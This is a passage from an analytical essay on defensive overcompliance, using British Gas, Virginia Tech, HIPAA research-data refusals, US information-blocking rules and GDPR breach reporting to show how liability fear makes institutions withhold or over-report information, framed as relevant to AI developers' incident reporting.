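# Defensive overcompliance: how fear of liability could reduce what AI developers report about safety

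## Why fear of penalties can make an institution share less

Defensive overcompliance means doing more than a rule requires, or refusing to do what it allows, to avoid the risk of a penalty. Economists and legal scholars have studied it, under various names, in negligence law, banking and corporate crime. The extra caution matters to outsiders when it deprives them of information, for example when an institution doesn't issue a warning or record a test result. The question now applies to AI too, because new laws in the United States and the European Union require AI developers to report some safety incidents.

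A British case from 2003 is a simple example. British Gas cut off the gas supply of George and Gertrude Bates, aged 89 and 86, over an unpaid bill of £140, and did not tell social services. In October the couple were found dead in their living room. George had died of hypothermia and Gertrude of a heart attack. As Akbar reported in *Pensioners found dead after gas was cut off over £140 bill* (2003), the company told the coroner's court that the Data Protection Act had prevented it from telling anyone about the disconnection. The Information Commissioner, who administered the Act, disagreed and said that a supplier could notify the relevant body if a customer's age or infirmity suggested a serious risk.

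On the Commissioner's reading, the Act allowed a phone call, so the silence was an example of what is usually called a chilling effect, the loss of lawful activity (here, sharing information) through fear of legal consequences. If Parliament had forbidden energy companies to tell anyone about a disconnection, whatever the danger, the rule itself would have required the silence, and Parliament could have ended it only by changing the rule. Withholding is a slightly wider term that covers keeping back both information an institution could lawfully share and information it ought to report.

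### Which mistake costs more

Anyone who holds sensitive information can be penalized for disclosing it, under privacy and secrecy rules, or for withholding it, under reporting duties. When staff cannot tell whether to disclose, they have good reason to lean toward whichever mistake would harm them less.

After the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, three federal departments investigated what had gone wrong. CBS News reported that teachers and administrators feared liability for sharing information about troubled students and did not know whether they could be held responsible for failing to share it. The risk of sharing was therefore clearer to them than the risk of withholding. A report described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Perilous privacy at Virginia Tech* found that legal complexity and worry about liability easily lead staff to withhold information by "default". Yet the university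 police could lawfully have told the gunman's parents about his earlier temporary detention.

A little arithmetic makes the mechanism clearer. Take a rule that forbids sharing but has exceptions, as the American health privacy law HIPAA does, and a hospital deciding whether to release some data that it believes an exception covers. Let *v* be what the hospital itself gains from sharing, in dollars. Let *p* be the chance, as the hospital sees it, that a regulator or court will call the release a violation, and let *F* be what a violation would cost, legal fees included. If refusing is free, the hospital shares only when

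*v* > *p* × *F*.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Battle for our Souls*, give the standard example of a million-dollar fine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imposed, which has an expected value of $1,000.

Now suppose the release is worth $2,000 to the hospital and $50,000 to everyone else, and the hospital believes it faces a 1 per cent risk of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10,000. The hospital refuses because it weighs that penalty against only its own $2,000 and leaves out the $50,000 benefit to others. As a result, $52,000 of value is lost.

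*p* measures the hospital's doubt, and the release may be lawful. A lawyer could remove the doubt, but the opinion would cost $3,000 and the hospital would gain only $2,000 if the lawyer approved the release, so it will not pay for one. Small doubts can therefore last for years. The hospital would change its mind only if the perceived risk fell below 0.2 per cent, the penalty fell below $200,000, or someone paid it more than $8,000 to go ahead.

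A reporting duty needs a different inequality. Let *q* be the chance that the authorities discover and punish silence, and *S* the penalty for it. Let *c* be the cost of preparing a report. Finally, let *L* be the expected follow-on liability, meaning the lawsuits, investigations or fines that the report makes more likely, apart from any penalty for not reporting. The institution reports only when

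*q* × *S* > *c* + *L*.

*L* includes only the expected lawsuit costs that reporting adds, because a company can also be sued if its silence is discovered. Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that the regulator will discover its silence and impose a $1 million penalty. Silence then costs it $100,000 on average. Reporting takes $20,000 of staff and lawyers' time and raises the chance of a $5 million lawsuit from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, which adds an average of $150,000. Since reporting would cost $170,000 on average, $70,000 more than silence, the company doesn't report.

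That is a violation, not overcompliance, but the same fear motivates it. A legislator could make reporting the better financial choice by raising the penalty above $1.7 million or by adding a safe harbour, a provision that protects a party from a stated liability if it meets stated conditions. If the statute shielded the company from lawsuits arising from the report, *L* would drop to about zero and the company would be $80,000 better off reporting.

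Penalties for silence are less likely to make an institution report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. There is no victim to complain, so *q*, the chance that the silence is discovered, is small. If *q* is 1 per cent, the expected cost of silence is $10,000, which is less than the cost of the paperwork alone.

The model treats the institution as a single calculating decision-maker, but its employees have their own incentives. The clerk or junior lawyer who answers the request probably sees none of the $2,000 and may expect the blame if something goes wrong, so *v* is close to zero for that person. Arlen and Kornhauser also review evidence that people make most ethical decisions by quick intuition, even when they believe they are deliberating. Their subject is corporate crime, but the point probably applies here too. The inequalities are therefore better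 at predicting the direction in which a rule change will shift behaviour than at predicting any particular refusal.

### Reporting too much

Withholding follows directly from both inequalities. When institutions have a duty to report, the same fear of penalties can instead lead them to over-report, sending the regulator so many reports the law does not require that the important ones are harder to find.

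A firm has reason to file needless reports when filing costs much less than the penalty it risks by staying silent. Suppose an event almost certainly falls outside the reporting duty, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the regulator will later penalize the firm $1 million for not reporting it. The expected cost of silence is $1,000, so if a report costs $500 to file, the firm files it. Over a thousand such events, the firm files a thousand reports, and only about one concerns something the regulator would have cared about.

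*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) formally models this effect in money-laundering reports. American banks must report activity they consider suspicious to the government, which deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not learn the rules and work around them. Regulators fine banks for missing a case (AmSouth Bank paid $50 million and Riggs Bank $25 million) but never for reporting an innocent customer. Because the short report form cannot convey everything a bank knows, investigators rely heavily on the fact that the bank chose to file. In the model, higher fines lead banks to report transactions they consider less suspicious. In the extreme case, banks report every transaction, and investigators learn no more than they would if banks reported none.

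The American record up to 2006 fits Takáts's argument. Over ten years, fines and the number of reports rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed level. Regulators called the pattern "defensive filing". This evidence is only suggestive, since prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Takáts proposes lowering the fines and perhaps charging banks a fee per report. Excessive reporting is also a concern with data breaches under European data protection law.

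So the higher penalty that led the silent company to report also leads every company with a doubtful, trivial event to report it.

### Choosing not to look

A third way for a company to reduce legal risk is avoided inquiry, which means not testing, investigating or writing something down because the result could create a duty or become evidence. The company then has less to report because it knows less. This is the hardest of the distortions to observe because it leaves no document.

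The main theoretical argument comes from *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994), and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) restates it with a worked example. Under the traditional American rule, a company is liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even when they disobeyed orders. This rule is meant to make companies police their staff. But policing has two opposing effects on a company's expected liability. It deters some employees from committing crimes, which lowers the liability, but it also makes the government more likely to learn of the crimes that still occur and penalize the company for them.

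In the example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the government detects each wrong with probability 1/5. If the fine for each detected wrong is *F*, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*. Monitoring cuts the number of wrongs to three but raises the probability of detection to 1/2, so the company expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F* in fines, plus the cost of monitoring. The company therefore saves money by not monitoring, and a larger fine increases the saving. Monitoring adds $500,000 to expected fines when the fine is $1 million per wrong, and $5 million when it is $10 million.

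A company's own findings can reach the government in several ways. Arlen and Kraakman point out that prosecutors can subpoena corporate records and that a company cannot invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination to protect them. Some statutes also provide bounties for informants. A brokerage that records its brokers' calls to catch fraud is therefore also creating evidence that prosecutors can use against it.

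The result can be less stark. If monitoring cuts the wrongs from five to two and raises detection only to 1/3, expected fines fall from *F* to two-thirds of *F*, so the company has some reason to monitor. It still monitors too little, because it saves only a third of a fine while monitoring prevents three wrongs.

Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on whether the company policed itself. If a company pays much less when it monitors, investigates and reports properly, looking for wrongdoing no longer puts it at a disadvantage. The discount has to be large enough, however, and Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the federal guidelines of 1991 offered too little, especially to large firms whose managers were involved. Crimes at publicly held firms lasted as long after the guidelines as before, though one would expect them to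 be shorter if firms had begun catching and reporting wrongdoing earlier.

The model seems to apply only partly to safety testing, because it concerns misconduct by employees, and a firm that tests its product usually gains something by finding a fault before customers do.

Companies should therefore be most likely to avoid an inquiry when its findings would help outsiders much more than the company. As a middle option, they can investigate through lawyers. Legal privilege lets a party keep certain communications with its lawyers, and work prepared for litigation, out of court. This makes the investigation less risky for the company, but also makes its findings less likely to reach anyone else.

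### Vague rules push both ways

Much of *p*, the perceived chance of a violation, comes from words like "reasonable" or "substantial", whose meaning nobody knows until a court applies them. This vagueness can make people more cautious, but *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that it can also make them less careful. That working paper for the Federal Trade Commission preceded the better-known 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

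They imagine a party choosing a level *x* of some risky activity, such as a railway deciding how many spark-throwing trains to run past farmland. A higher *x* benefits the railway and raises the expected harm to others, *H*(*x*). The socially best level, *x\**, is the point where a little more activity would bring the railway exactly as much benefit as it costs the farmers. A court will fix the permitted limit only afterwards. The railway knows just the probability *G*(*x*) that its chosen level will turn out to be over the limit, in which case it pays for all the harm. At *x\**, its net gain from going slightly further is

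[1 − *G*(*x\**)] × *H*′(*x\**) − *G*′(*x\**) × *H*(*x\**),

where the prime mark means the rate of increase as *x* rises. The left-hand term is the extra harm multiplied by the chance of escaping liability, and it tempts the railway to go too far. The right-hand term is the added chance of having to pay for the whole harm, and it holds the railway back. If the right-hand term is larger, the railway overcomplies. If it is smaller, the railway undercomplies.

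Suppose a firm's activity causes $100,000 of expected harm and the firm sees a 50 per cent chance of liability, so it expects to pay $50,000. A $10,000 precaution would reduce the harm by only $5,000, so it would be wasteful. But it would also make the firm look more careful and cut the chance of liability to 30 per cent. The firm would then expect to pay 30 per cent of $95,000, or $28,500. It would take the precaution because spending $10,000 would save it $21,500 in expected payments.

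Suppose the standard is so unclear that taking care hardly affects the verdict. A precaution costing $10,000 would prevent $15,000 of harm but lower the chance of liability only to 49 per cent. The firm's expected payments would fall by $8,350, to $41,650. Because that saving is less than $10,000, the firm would skip the precaution even though it was worth taking.

The distortion remains even if courts err equally often in both directions. Overcompliance depends on a jump in the penalty, where a slight breach makes the violator liable for the full harm. A privacy rule with a huge fine for a small slip has this kind of jump, which leads institutions to refuse to share information. If violators paid only for the harm beyond the permitted level, the incentive to overcomply would disappear and only undercompliance would remain. Risk aversion adds to the caution. The standard advice to multiply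 penalties when detection is unlikely can deter too much, because parties also lower their chance of punishment by taking more care. A duty to report "serious" events may lead one firm to report needlessly and another to report nothing, betting that no court would call its event serious.

### Telling fear from an excuse

An institution that already wants to keep quiet can use the same legal risk as an excuse. Ministers suspected British Gas of doing this. The Health Secretary, John Reid, said that private firms and public agencies should not use the Data Protection Act to excuse their failures, according to The Independent's *Government to review privacy Act*, though he also wanted a review of whether the Act's terms needed clarifying. Community Care reported that the Information Commissioner, Richard Thomas, had rejected the same defence from Humberside Police, who had deleted records about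 the Soham murderer.

The most useful evidence comes from a change in legal risk that does not affect other motives. If a regulator confirms in writing that a disclosure is lawful, or a legislature creates a safe harbour, *p* or *L* falls, and institutions that kept quiet out of fear should start to share. If they stay silent after having time to learn of the change and trust it, something else was probably keeping them quiet. Similar institutions just outside the rule's scope make a good comparison, since a general decline in openness would appear among them too.

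Another way to tell fear from a pretext is to look at what the institution gave up by refusing. Fear makes a hospital turn down disclosures it would have gained from, because the benefit *v* is positive but smaller than the expected penalty *p* × *F*. An institution using fear as a pretext need not give up any benefit. A hospital that refuses a paid and flattering research collaboration is therefore a more convincing case of fear than a company that declines to publish an embarrassing finding. The company's refusal is weak evidence either way, because embarrassing findings also attract lawsuits.

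Documents written before any dispute are better evidence than explanations given afterwards, especially if they show that someone asked a lawyer or the regulator what the rule allowed. Legal privilege often hides these documents. Complaints to legislators are weaker evidence because firms can have a reason to object to vague rules whether or not the public loses any information. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) summarises a model in which greater uncertainty hurts firms whenever larger departures from the law make enforcement more likely.

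The evidence that British Gas acted out of fear of penalties is mixed. Its spokesman said the company had routinely told social services about disconnections until ten years earlier, when it stopped on advice that the Act made this unlawful. Stopping on legal advice is consistent with fear. But ten years before the inquest was 1993, and the Act in force at the time of the inquest dated from 1998, with an earlier one from 1984, so the change coincided with neither. The company also said that Mrs Bates had shown no sign of being unable to cope when its representative called in June. If so, it may never have considered warning social services. It would be more informative to know whether the company resumed notifying them after the Commissioner said publicly that it could.

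## Health privacy: hospitals and researchers under HIPAA

The effects of the American health privacy rule are better documented than those of the British Gas case, because researchers who relied on hospital data counted what they lost after the rule took effect in April 2003. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It applies to health plans, the clearinghouses that process medical claims, and doctors, hospitals and other providers that handle claims and similar transactions electronically. It protects identifiable information about a person's health or care, whether on paper or on a computer. The rule often doesn't apply directly to university researchers, but it applies to the hospitals whose records they need.

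### Most disclosures are optional

*Sharing clinical research data in the United States* explains that a covered institution may use or share patients' health information only where HIPAA permits or requires it. The permissions are broad, and they allow a hospital to share records to treat a patient or collect payment. *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice* notes that a hospital may also send records to public health authorities without asking the patient.

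HIPAA's privacy rule lets hospitals share patient records with researchers in several ways. The patient can sign an authorization. An institutional review board (an ethics committee) or a similar privacy board can waive that requirement if the risk to privacy is minimal and the study needs both the waiver and the records to be practicable. The hospital can also release a "limited dataset", which leaves out 16 direct identifiers, under an agreement about its use. The rule doesn't cover data that contain none of 18 listed identifiers.

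HIPAA requires a hospital to disclose records only to patients who request their own and to HHS when it investigates. A hospital that refused to share records with a researcher or another hospital therefore did not violate HIPAA, whatever its reason. In terms of the earlier inequality, only sharing carried an expected penalty.

HIPAA's civil fines were modest until 2009, at most $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement, although a person who knowingly disclosed records for gain could go to prison for up to ten years. Congress then created four tiers of fines based on blame. The minimum fine per violation became $100 if the institution could not reasonably have known of it, $1,000 if it had reasonable cause, $10,000 for wilful neglect that it promptly corrected and $50,000 for wilful neglect that it did not. The yearly cap for repeated violations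 rose to $1.5 million. HHS has since adjusted the amounts for inflation and lowered the caps for the less serious tiers.

### What researchers reported

A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, concluded in *Beyond the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Nass, Levit and Gostin, 2009) that the rule protected privacy less well than it should and impeded important research. The chapter *Effect of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research* presents the evidence, which includes surveys, interviews and focus groups with 3,211 people, as well as studies that measured the rule's effects directly.

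The committee commissioned the largest survey from Roberta Ness, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh. In 2007 thirteen epidemiological societies emailed it to 10,347 addresses, and the analysis covered 1,527 people who had applied to a review board since the rule took effect. Ness asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much harder the rule had made research, and 68 per cent chose 4 or 5. Only 26 per cent thought it had greatly improved confidentiality. The response rate is unknown because many epidemiologists belong to several societies and an unknown number had never applied to a board. People with a grievance also had more reason to reply. Even if the 68 per cent figure is accurate, it doesn't separate excess caution from the burden of the rule itself, since signed forms and longer reviews make research harder even when every hospital applies the rule exactly.

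The committee also commissioned a survey of the Cancer Research Network, whose members work in research centres attached to health care systems. Of 235 investigators, 89 replied. Of those who did, 74 per cent had had a study affected by the rule, and 65 per cent said they hesitated to pursue some ideas because of it. Yet 59 per cent thought it had strengthened patients' privacy.

A companion survey went to review board administrators at 15 centres, and 11 answered. Seven agreed that the rule had made research more difficult. Four said their boards made every investigator on a study, including those at other sites, prove that they had taken privacy training, which the rule doesn't require. The number is tiny, but this is better evidence of overcompliance than any rating of difficulty because the administrators reported the extra requirement themselves.

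The Association of Academic Health Centers held focus groups with researchers and compliance staff at five institutions in the autumn of 2007. Participants described overly conservative interpretations of HIPAA, and said that some hospitals and community doctors had given up research rather than try to comply. Focus groups at five institutions can't show how common either problem was, and the association represents institutions that bear the burden of complying. Those who gave up may not have been overcautious, since a small practice that enrols a handful of patients might reasonably decide that the paperwork isn't worth it. Compliance staff did much of the interpreting, so it would help to know how far they shared the complaint about conservative interpretations.

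AcademyHealth, a professional society for health services researchers, asked directly about fear of penalties. Among 396 lead investigators, 16 per cent said this fear had prevented institutions from providing data, and another 10 per cent said institutions had passed up research because of worries about data privacy. A further 24 per cent said institutions had considered the penalties but released the data anyway, and nearly 30 per cent didn't know. The investigators were reporting their beliefs about other people's motives, so the "don't know" answers may be the most reliable.

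### Recruitment and consent

Ness had already published figures from her own University of Pittsburgh study of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. These figures are more informative than the surveys because the institution holding the records changed its policy while the rule stayed the same. *Effect of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research* gives the weekly numbers.

| Period | Policy on waivers of authorization | Women recruited per week |
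|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | Privacy Rule not yet in force | 12.4 |
| April–September 2003 | None granted | 2.5 |
| October 2003–May 2004 | Granted, if the woman's own care provider agreed to the approach | 5.7 |
| June 2004 | Withdrawn after a merger | 3.3 |

Recruitment more than doubled when the institution began to grant waivers, and fell by about 40 per cent when it stopped. The Privacy Rule allowed waivers throughout, so it cannot explain those changes. Its criteria for a waiver also don't include the care provider's consent, a requirement that Ness blamed for keeping recruitment below the old level. In 2002, before the rule took effect, the institution had also halted recruitment for four months while it decided what to do. It clearly used its discretion cautiously, but the figures don't show whether it did so because it feared a penalty, and the last period covers only one month of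 one study.

Other early losses were easier to reverse. Wolf and Bennett tracked the recruitment of veterans for a study linked to a cancer prevention trial. Once the rule took effect, research assistants could no longer approach patients themselves. Weekly recruitment fell from 7 to 1.9, and the cost per patient rose from $49 to $169. The team then had the clinic's desk staff introduce the study and stationed an assistant in a prominent spot in the clinic. Recruitment recovered to 7.1 a week but later slipped to 5.2. A survey taken in 2003 would have reached such a study when its recruitment was lowest.

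Armstrong and colleagues (2005) found that consent to follow-up in a University of Michigan registry of acute heart disease fell from 96 to 34 per cent after the rule took effect. Before the rule, patients could agree over the telephone to answer a questionnaire six months after treatment. Afterwards, the researchers needed written consent and a signed authorization. The patients who consented under the rule were older and more often married and white, and fewer of them had died by six months, so the registry would have made heart patients look healthier than they were. Most of the fall in consent seems to result from the rule as written, because it requires a signed authorization unless a board waives it.

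A randomized experiment suggests that the authorization form alone reduces participation by less than that. Beebe and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic divided 6,939 people into two groups and required only one group to return a one-page HIPAA form. About 40 per cent of that group took part, compared with 55 per cent of the other, and the researchers detected no bias in who replied. The two studies differ too much to subtract one result from the other, but the length and wording of the paperwork probably mattered.

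Institutions had a good deal of control over how long and difficult their authorization forms were. Breese and colleagues collected templates from the 125 academic medical centres with the most federal research funding and from 31 independent review boards. The templates added about two pages to a consent form, and the median one required the reading level of a first-year university student. Breese and colleagues believed that many institutions saw the templates as protection against liability rather than as a way to inform patients. The regulation's own wording also seems to have been a problem. When Shen and colleagues wrote a form for a school obesity programme mostly in sentences taken from the regulation, only 21 per cent of parents signed.

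### The same rule, read differently

Institutions that received the same request often gave different answers, which suggests that the rule itself didn't force these refusals. Nass and colleagues describe "extreme variability" in how review boards interpreted the regulations and what they approved.

Lydon-Rochelle and Holt, at the University of Washington, asked 19 hospitals for records to check the accuracy of birth data. Their own review board had approved the study, and HIPAA allowed the hospitals to rely on that approval, but none did. Ten gave the study a quick internal review. The other nine insisted on a full review, and cited the rule's civil and criminal penalties as their main reason for refusing a shorter process or another board's decision. This is the most direct evidence that fear of penalties changed behaviour, because the boards gave the reason themselves while deciding a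 real request. The result was delay and duplicated work. The hospitals were still getting used to the rule when they received the request.

Newgard and colleagues sent 27 hospitals in Los Angeles County the same plan for an observational study of injured children, which clearly qualified for a waiver. Six hospitals refused to take part, and the others took a median of 118 days to approve it. Before HIPAA, all 27 had accepted a far riskier proposal, a trial that tested an emergency airway treatment on children without prior consent. The researchers blamed the Privacy Rule and the risks that hospitals associated with research, but admitted they couldn't prove it. Hospitals might also have valued a trial of emergency treatment more than a study of car crashes.

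The rule did not apply to the European sites in an international trial of a drug for brain injury. All of them recorded the ages of the patients they had screened, but only 5 of 15 American sites did. The other ten recorded only whether the patient met the entry criteria. Yet even under the rule's list of 18 identifiers, a hospital may state the age of anyone under 90. Ten of the American sites also gave the date and time of injury. It is less clear whether the rule allowed this, because exact dates are on the list.

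The clearest error involved cancer reporting. California law requires hospitals to report cancer cases to a state registry, and HIPAA did not override that duty. But after HIPAA's privacy rule took effect, 17 hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area restricted the registry's access to patient data. The dispute lasted two years and nearly ended a study of why African Americans in the area had higher rates of lung cancer. A settlement then restored full access.

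Ness tried to measure such disagreement more widely by surveying epidemiologists about five studies. The rule would have let a board approve each one without patients' authorization, either outright or with a waiver. Depending on the study, 4.7 to 33.8 per cent of the epidemiologists expected their own board to reject it, and 13 to 27 per cent couldn't predict the outcome. Their boards might have been more lenient than they expected, but a researcher who expects a refusal may never apply. In the AcademyHealth survey, 10 per cent had held back a study for that reason.

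### Fear and actual penalties

When the nine Washington boards cited HIPAA's penalties, HHS had never imposed one. It issued its first civil fine under the Privacy Rule in February 2011, nearly eight years after the rule took effect, although it had already settled a few cases for money, mostly over lost or carelessly discarded records. It fined Cignet Health, a Maryland clinic operator, $4.3 million: $1.3 million for refusing to give 41 patients copies of their own records, and $3 million for then failing to cooperate with the investigation.

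A hospital that knew this record would have estimated the risk of a fine for releasing records for research in good faith as close to zero. Some boards may have overestimated that risk because the rule was new, and others may have been thinking about lawsuits. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, but by 2003 patients had sued individual board members in several cases about research. Members also gained little from approving someone else's study. The Institute of Medicine committee recommended protecting them from civil suits over good-faith decisions. It also thought that institutions might worry less if HHS stated more plainly that it sought compliance before imposing penalties.

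HHS has continued to enforce in favour of disclosure, but slowly. It later began a series of cases about patients' access to their own records. *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026) describes the 55th, in which Azul Vision took almost two years to hand over one patient's records and paid $50,000 in August 2026. HHS also pursues security failures. In June, for example, it announced a settlement with the health plan of Spencer Gifts, a retail chain, after a ransomware attack (HHS, 2026). Neither case resembles that of a hospital that releases records to a researcher on a reasonable reading of the rule.

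### HIPAA as an excuse

Since the legal danger was so small, some institutions that cited HIPAA probably had other reasons to refuse, such as saving staff time. In interviews for a federal health research agency, 42 per cent of respondents said that many small institutions and those serving disadvantaged groups were staying out of research because they couldn't meet all the requirements. These institutions lacked resources, and making the rule less frightening without reducing the paperwork would not solve that problem.

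Other reasons were commercial. A hospital that makes it hard to move records may keep patients who would otherwise go to a competitor, and a software company may want customers to depend on its own system. The federal office for health information technology (ONC) told Congress in 2015 that providers sometimes cited the Privacy Rule when refusing to share records for treatment, which the rule specifically permits. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most EHR vendors still applying information blocking practices, study finds*, 55 per cent of 89 organizations that pass records between providers said that sellers of record software obstructed sharing at least some of the time. The most common method was charging excessive prices.

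These findings concern medical records moving between businesses. They don't show that the research refusals were pretexts, because a hospital doesn't lose patients by sharing records with an epidemiologist. For research, administrative convenience is the more plausible alternative to fear as an explanation, but we can't tell from the studies which was responsible unless a board gave its reasons. The surveys also recorded mainly the views of people who bore the burden. Patients whose information stayed private because a board was cautious had no comparable way to report a benefit.

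### Making refusal punishable

Congress changed the incentives in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which created a penalty for withholding health information, as AI reporting laws later did for failing to report incidents. ONC's *Enforcement Alert* defines "information blocking" as a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires the practice or it falls under one of a limited set of exceptions, some of which protect privacy and security. After the rules took effect in April 2021, a hospital might have no lawful ground to refuse a disclosure that HIPAA permitted but did not require.

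In July 2023, HHS OIG, the department's inspector general, issued a rule that allows fines of up to $1 million per information blocking violation. As McDermott's *HHS announces information blocking enforcement “crackdown”* explains, the fines apply to developers of certified software and to the exchanges and networks that carry records. Doctors and hospitals are liable only if they know that a practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere with sharing. This requirement protects a clerk who honestly misreads HIPAA, but not a hospital that uses HIPAA as a pretext for withholding records.

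Providers are not fined for information blocking. *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that, under the penalties HHS set in 2024, doctors can lose some Medicare income and some reputation, because ONC will publish offenders' names. Reynolds thinks most medical practices aren't hiding records on purpose but are following old habits, such as holding back laboratory results until a doctor signs them off.

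For years nobody enforced the information-blocking rules. Spencer Fane's *Information blocking enforcement on the horizon* reports that in February 2026 Thomas Keane, the HHS official in charge, said there had been no enforcement actions since the Act passed. Keane also announced that HHS had begun sending notices to software developers. The Sequoia Project, which works on the exchange of health records, notes that these are not penalties, though they can lead to the loss of certification or to proceedings for a fine. Parsons Behle's *Information blocking enforcement has arrived* called the first five years "a rule with no bite" and noted that no one had yet received a public penalty. At the end of August Fisher was still asking when enforcement would come. Complaints kept growing, from more than 1,600 in mid-February to 2,450 in October. Landi's (2026) *HHS finalizes rule to ease health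 IT certification requirements* reported that in October HHS also finalized a wider rule on health software but put off its proposed changes to the information-blocking provisions.

Hospitals' reports of information blocking by others nevertheless fell, according to ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026), which draws on a national survey.

| Share of hospitals that perceived | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
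|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible blocking by anyone | 42% | 32% | 27% | 19% |
| Possible blocking by health care providers | 36% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Possible blocking by software developers | 17% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| Refusal by providers to exchange patient information | 26% | 15% | 9% | 6% |

Penalties do not easily explain the timing. Perceived blocking by providers fell most between 2021 and 2022, two years before HHS set the penalties for providers, and rose slightly afterward. Some providers may have acted early because they expected penalties, or because the law now required them to share. In ONC's *Updated Insights on Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking*, the first explanation for the early drop is that providers changed their practices in response to the rules. But hospital leaders may also have changed their idea of what counts as blocking as they learned the legal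 definition. Reported refusals, in the last row of the table, fell in every survey, and a changed definition is less likely to explain that decline because a refusal is easy to recognize. Better software could also have contributed, and there is no group of exempt American hospitals for comparison.

The organizations that pass records between providers also reported improvement, from a much worse starting point. Olsen's *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent had encountered at least one possible case of information blocking in 2019, compared with 71 per cent in 2025. ONC's *Trends in State, Local, and Regional Health Information Organizations’ Experiences* cautions that these too are perceptions, and that whether a practice is information blocking depends on the facts of each case.

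None of these figures covers requests from researchers, and the new law helps researchers less. A hospital may still refuse a request that doesn't meet a HIPAA condition, such as having a signed authorization or a waiver from a board. The hospital's own board often decides whether to grant the waiver.

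## Data protection: breach reports and research data under the GDPR

The United States has one statute that penalizes hospitals for sharing health information and another that penalizes them for withholding it. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), penalizes both mistakes, though in different situations. Since 25 May 2018, organizations have risked a fine for failing to report a data breach to a regulator, but not for reporting a breach too minor to require it. They also risk a fine for sending personal data outside Europe without adequate protection, but usually risk nothing under the GDPR by refusing to send the data. Legal caution should therefore produce too many breach reports and too few transfers to foreign researchers. The evidence of excess reporting is much stronger than the evidence of needless refusals.

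### The duty to report a breach

Article 33 of the GDPR applies when a security failure, whether an attack or an accident, leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data. A letter sent to the wrong address can qualify. The British law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the organization must notify its regulator "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, counting nights and weekends. The organization may skip this notification only if the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

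The organization can send details as it learns them, but it still has to decide within three days whether to report at all. A company that has just discovered an intruder often can't tell what the intruder took, so it can't be confident that the risk is low.

Failing to report a breach falls under the lower of the GDPR's two tiers of fines, with a maximum of €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum is €100 million. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of paying that has an expected cost of €10,000, which is probably more than a short report about a trivial breach would cost. Regulators rarely impose fines near the maximum, but nobody knew that in the summer of 2018, when the GDPR had just taken effect.

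### What British organizations reported

Pinsent Masons' *GDPR* (2019) gives figures from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator. Breach reports rose from fewer than 400 in April 2018 to more than 1,700 in June, and the ICO received 11,562 in the nine months to 25 February 2019. The new reporting requirement could explain most of that jump without fear of fines, because most British organizations had no legal duty to report a breach before the GDPR.

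Better evidence of over-reporting comes from a 2018 speech by James Dipple-Johnstone, the deputy information commissioner. The ICO's breach phone line was receiving about 500 calls a week, and about a third of the incidents callers discussed with staff turned out not to be reportable. This shows that many organizations misunderstood the threshold, but not that a third of written reports were unnecessary, since a firm could learn by phone that it needn't report, which took only a few minutes of the regulator's time.

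In the first nine months the ICO also closed 7,771 matters without further action, which Pinsent Masons gives as 66 per cent of the incidents reported. This figure isn't an over-reporting rate either, since the law requires a report even when the risk is modest, and the ICO may close such a case because the organization has already dealt with the problem. But the ICO still had a backlog in February 2019 and would probably have closed some of those cases without action too.

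Dipple-Johnstone gave three reasons why organizations reported too much. Some wanted to be transparent, some thought the law required them to report everything, and some wanted to "manage their perceived risk". Only the last is defensive overcompliance. Stuart Davey, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, put more weight on fear. He said that the ICO had given little detailed guidance on the threshold and that many organizations were reporting as a precaution, to avoid breaking the new rules or receiving a large fine. His firm sells advice on whether to report, so it gains if clients think the decision is difficult. But his colleague Anna Flanagan warned against needless reports, which she said could attract unwanted attention from the regulator.

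A company can over-report and withhold information in the same document, and some of the reports contained very little. Dipple-Johnstone complained about hearing from someone who said a breach affected many customers but whose general counsel had not authorized them to say more. The lawyer may have wanted to check the facts. But a quick, vague report also protects the company, because it removes the risk of a fine for not reporting and leaves out details that could help someone who later sues.

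### Serious breaches and lawsuits

Fear of lawsuits probably matters most when a breach is serious. If a company reports a misdirected email, the regulator doesn't normally publish the report, and nobody is likely to sue. But when a breach poses a high risk to customers, the company has to tell them, and they can then claim compensation.

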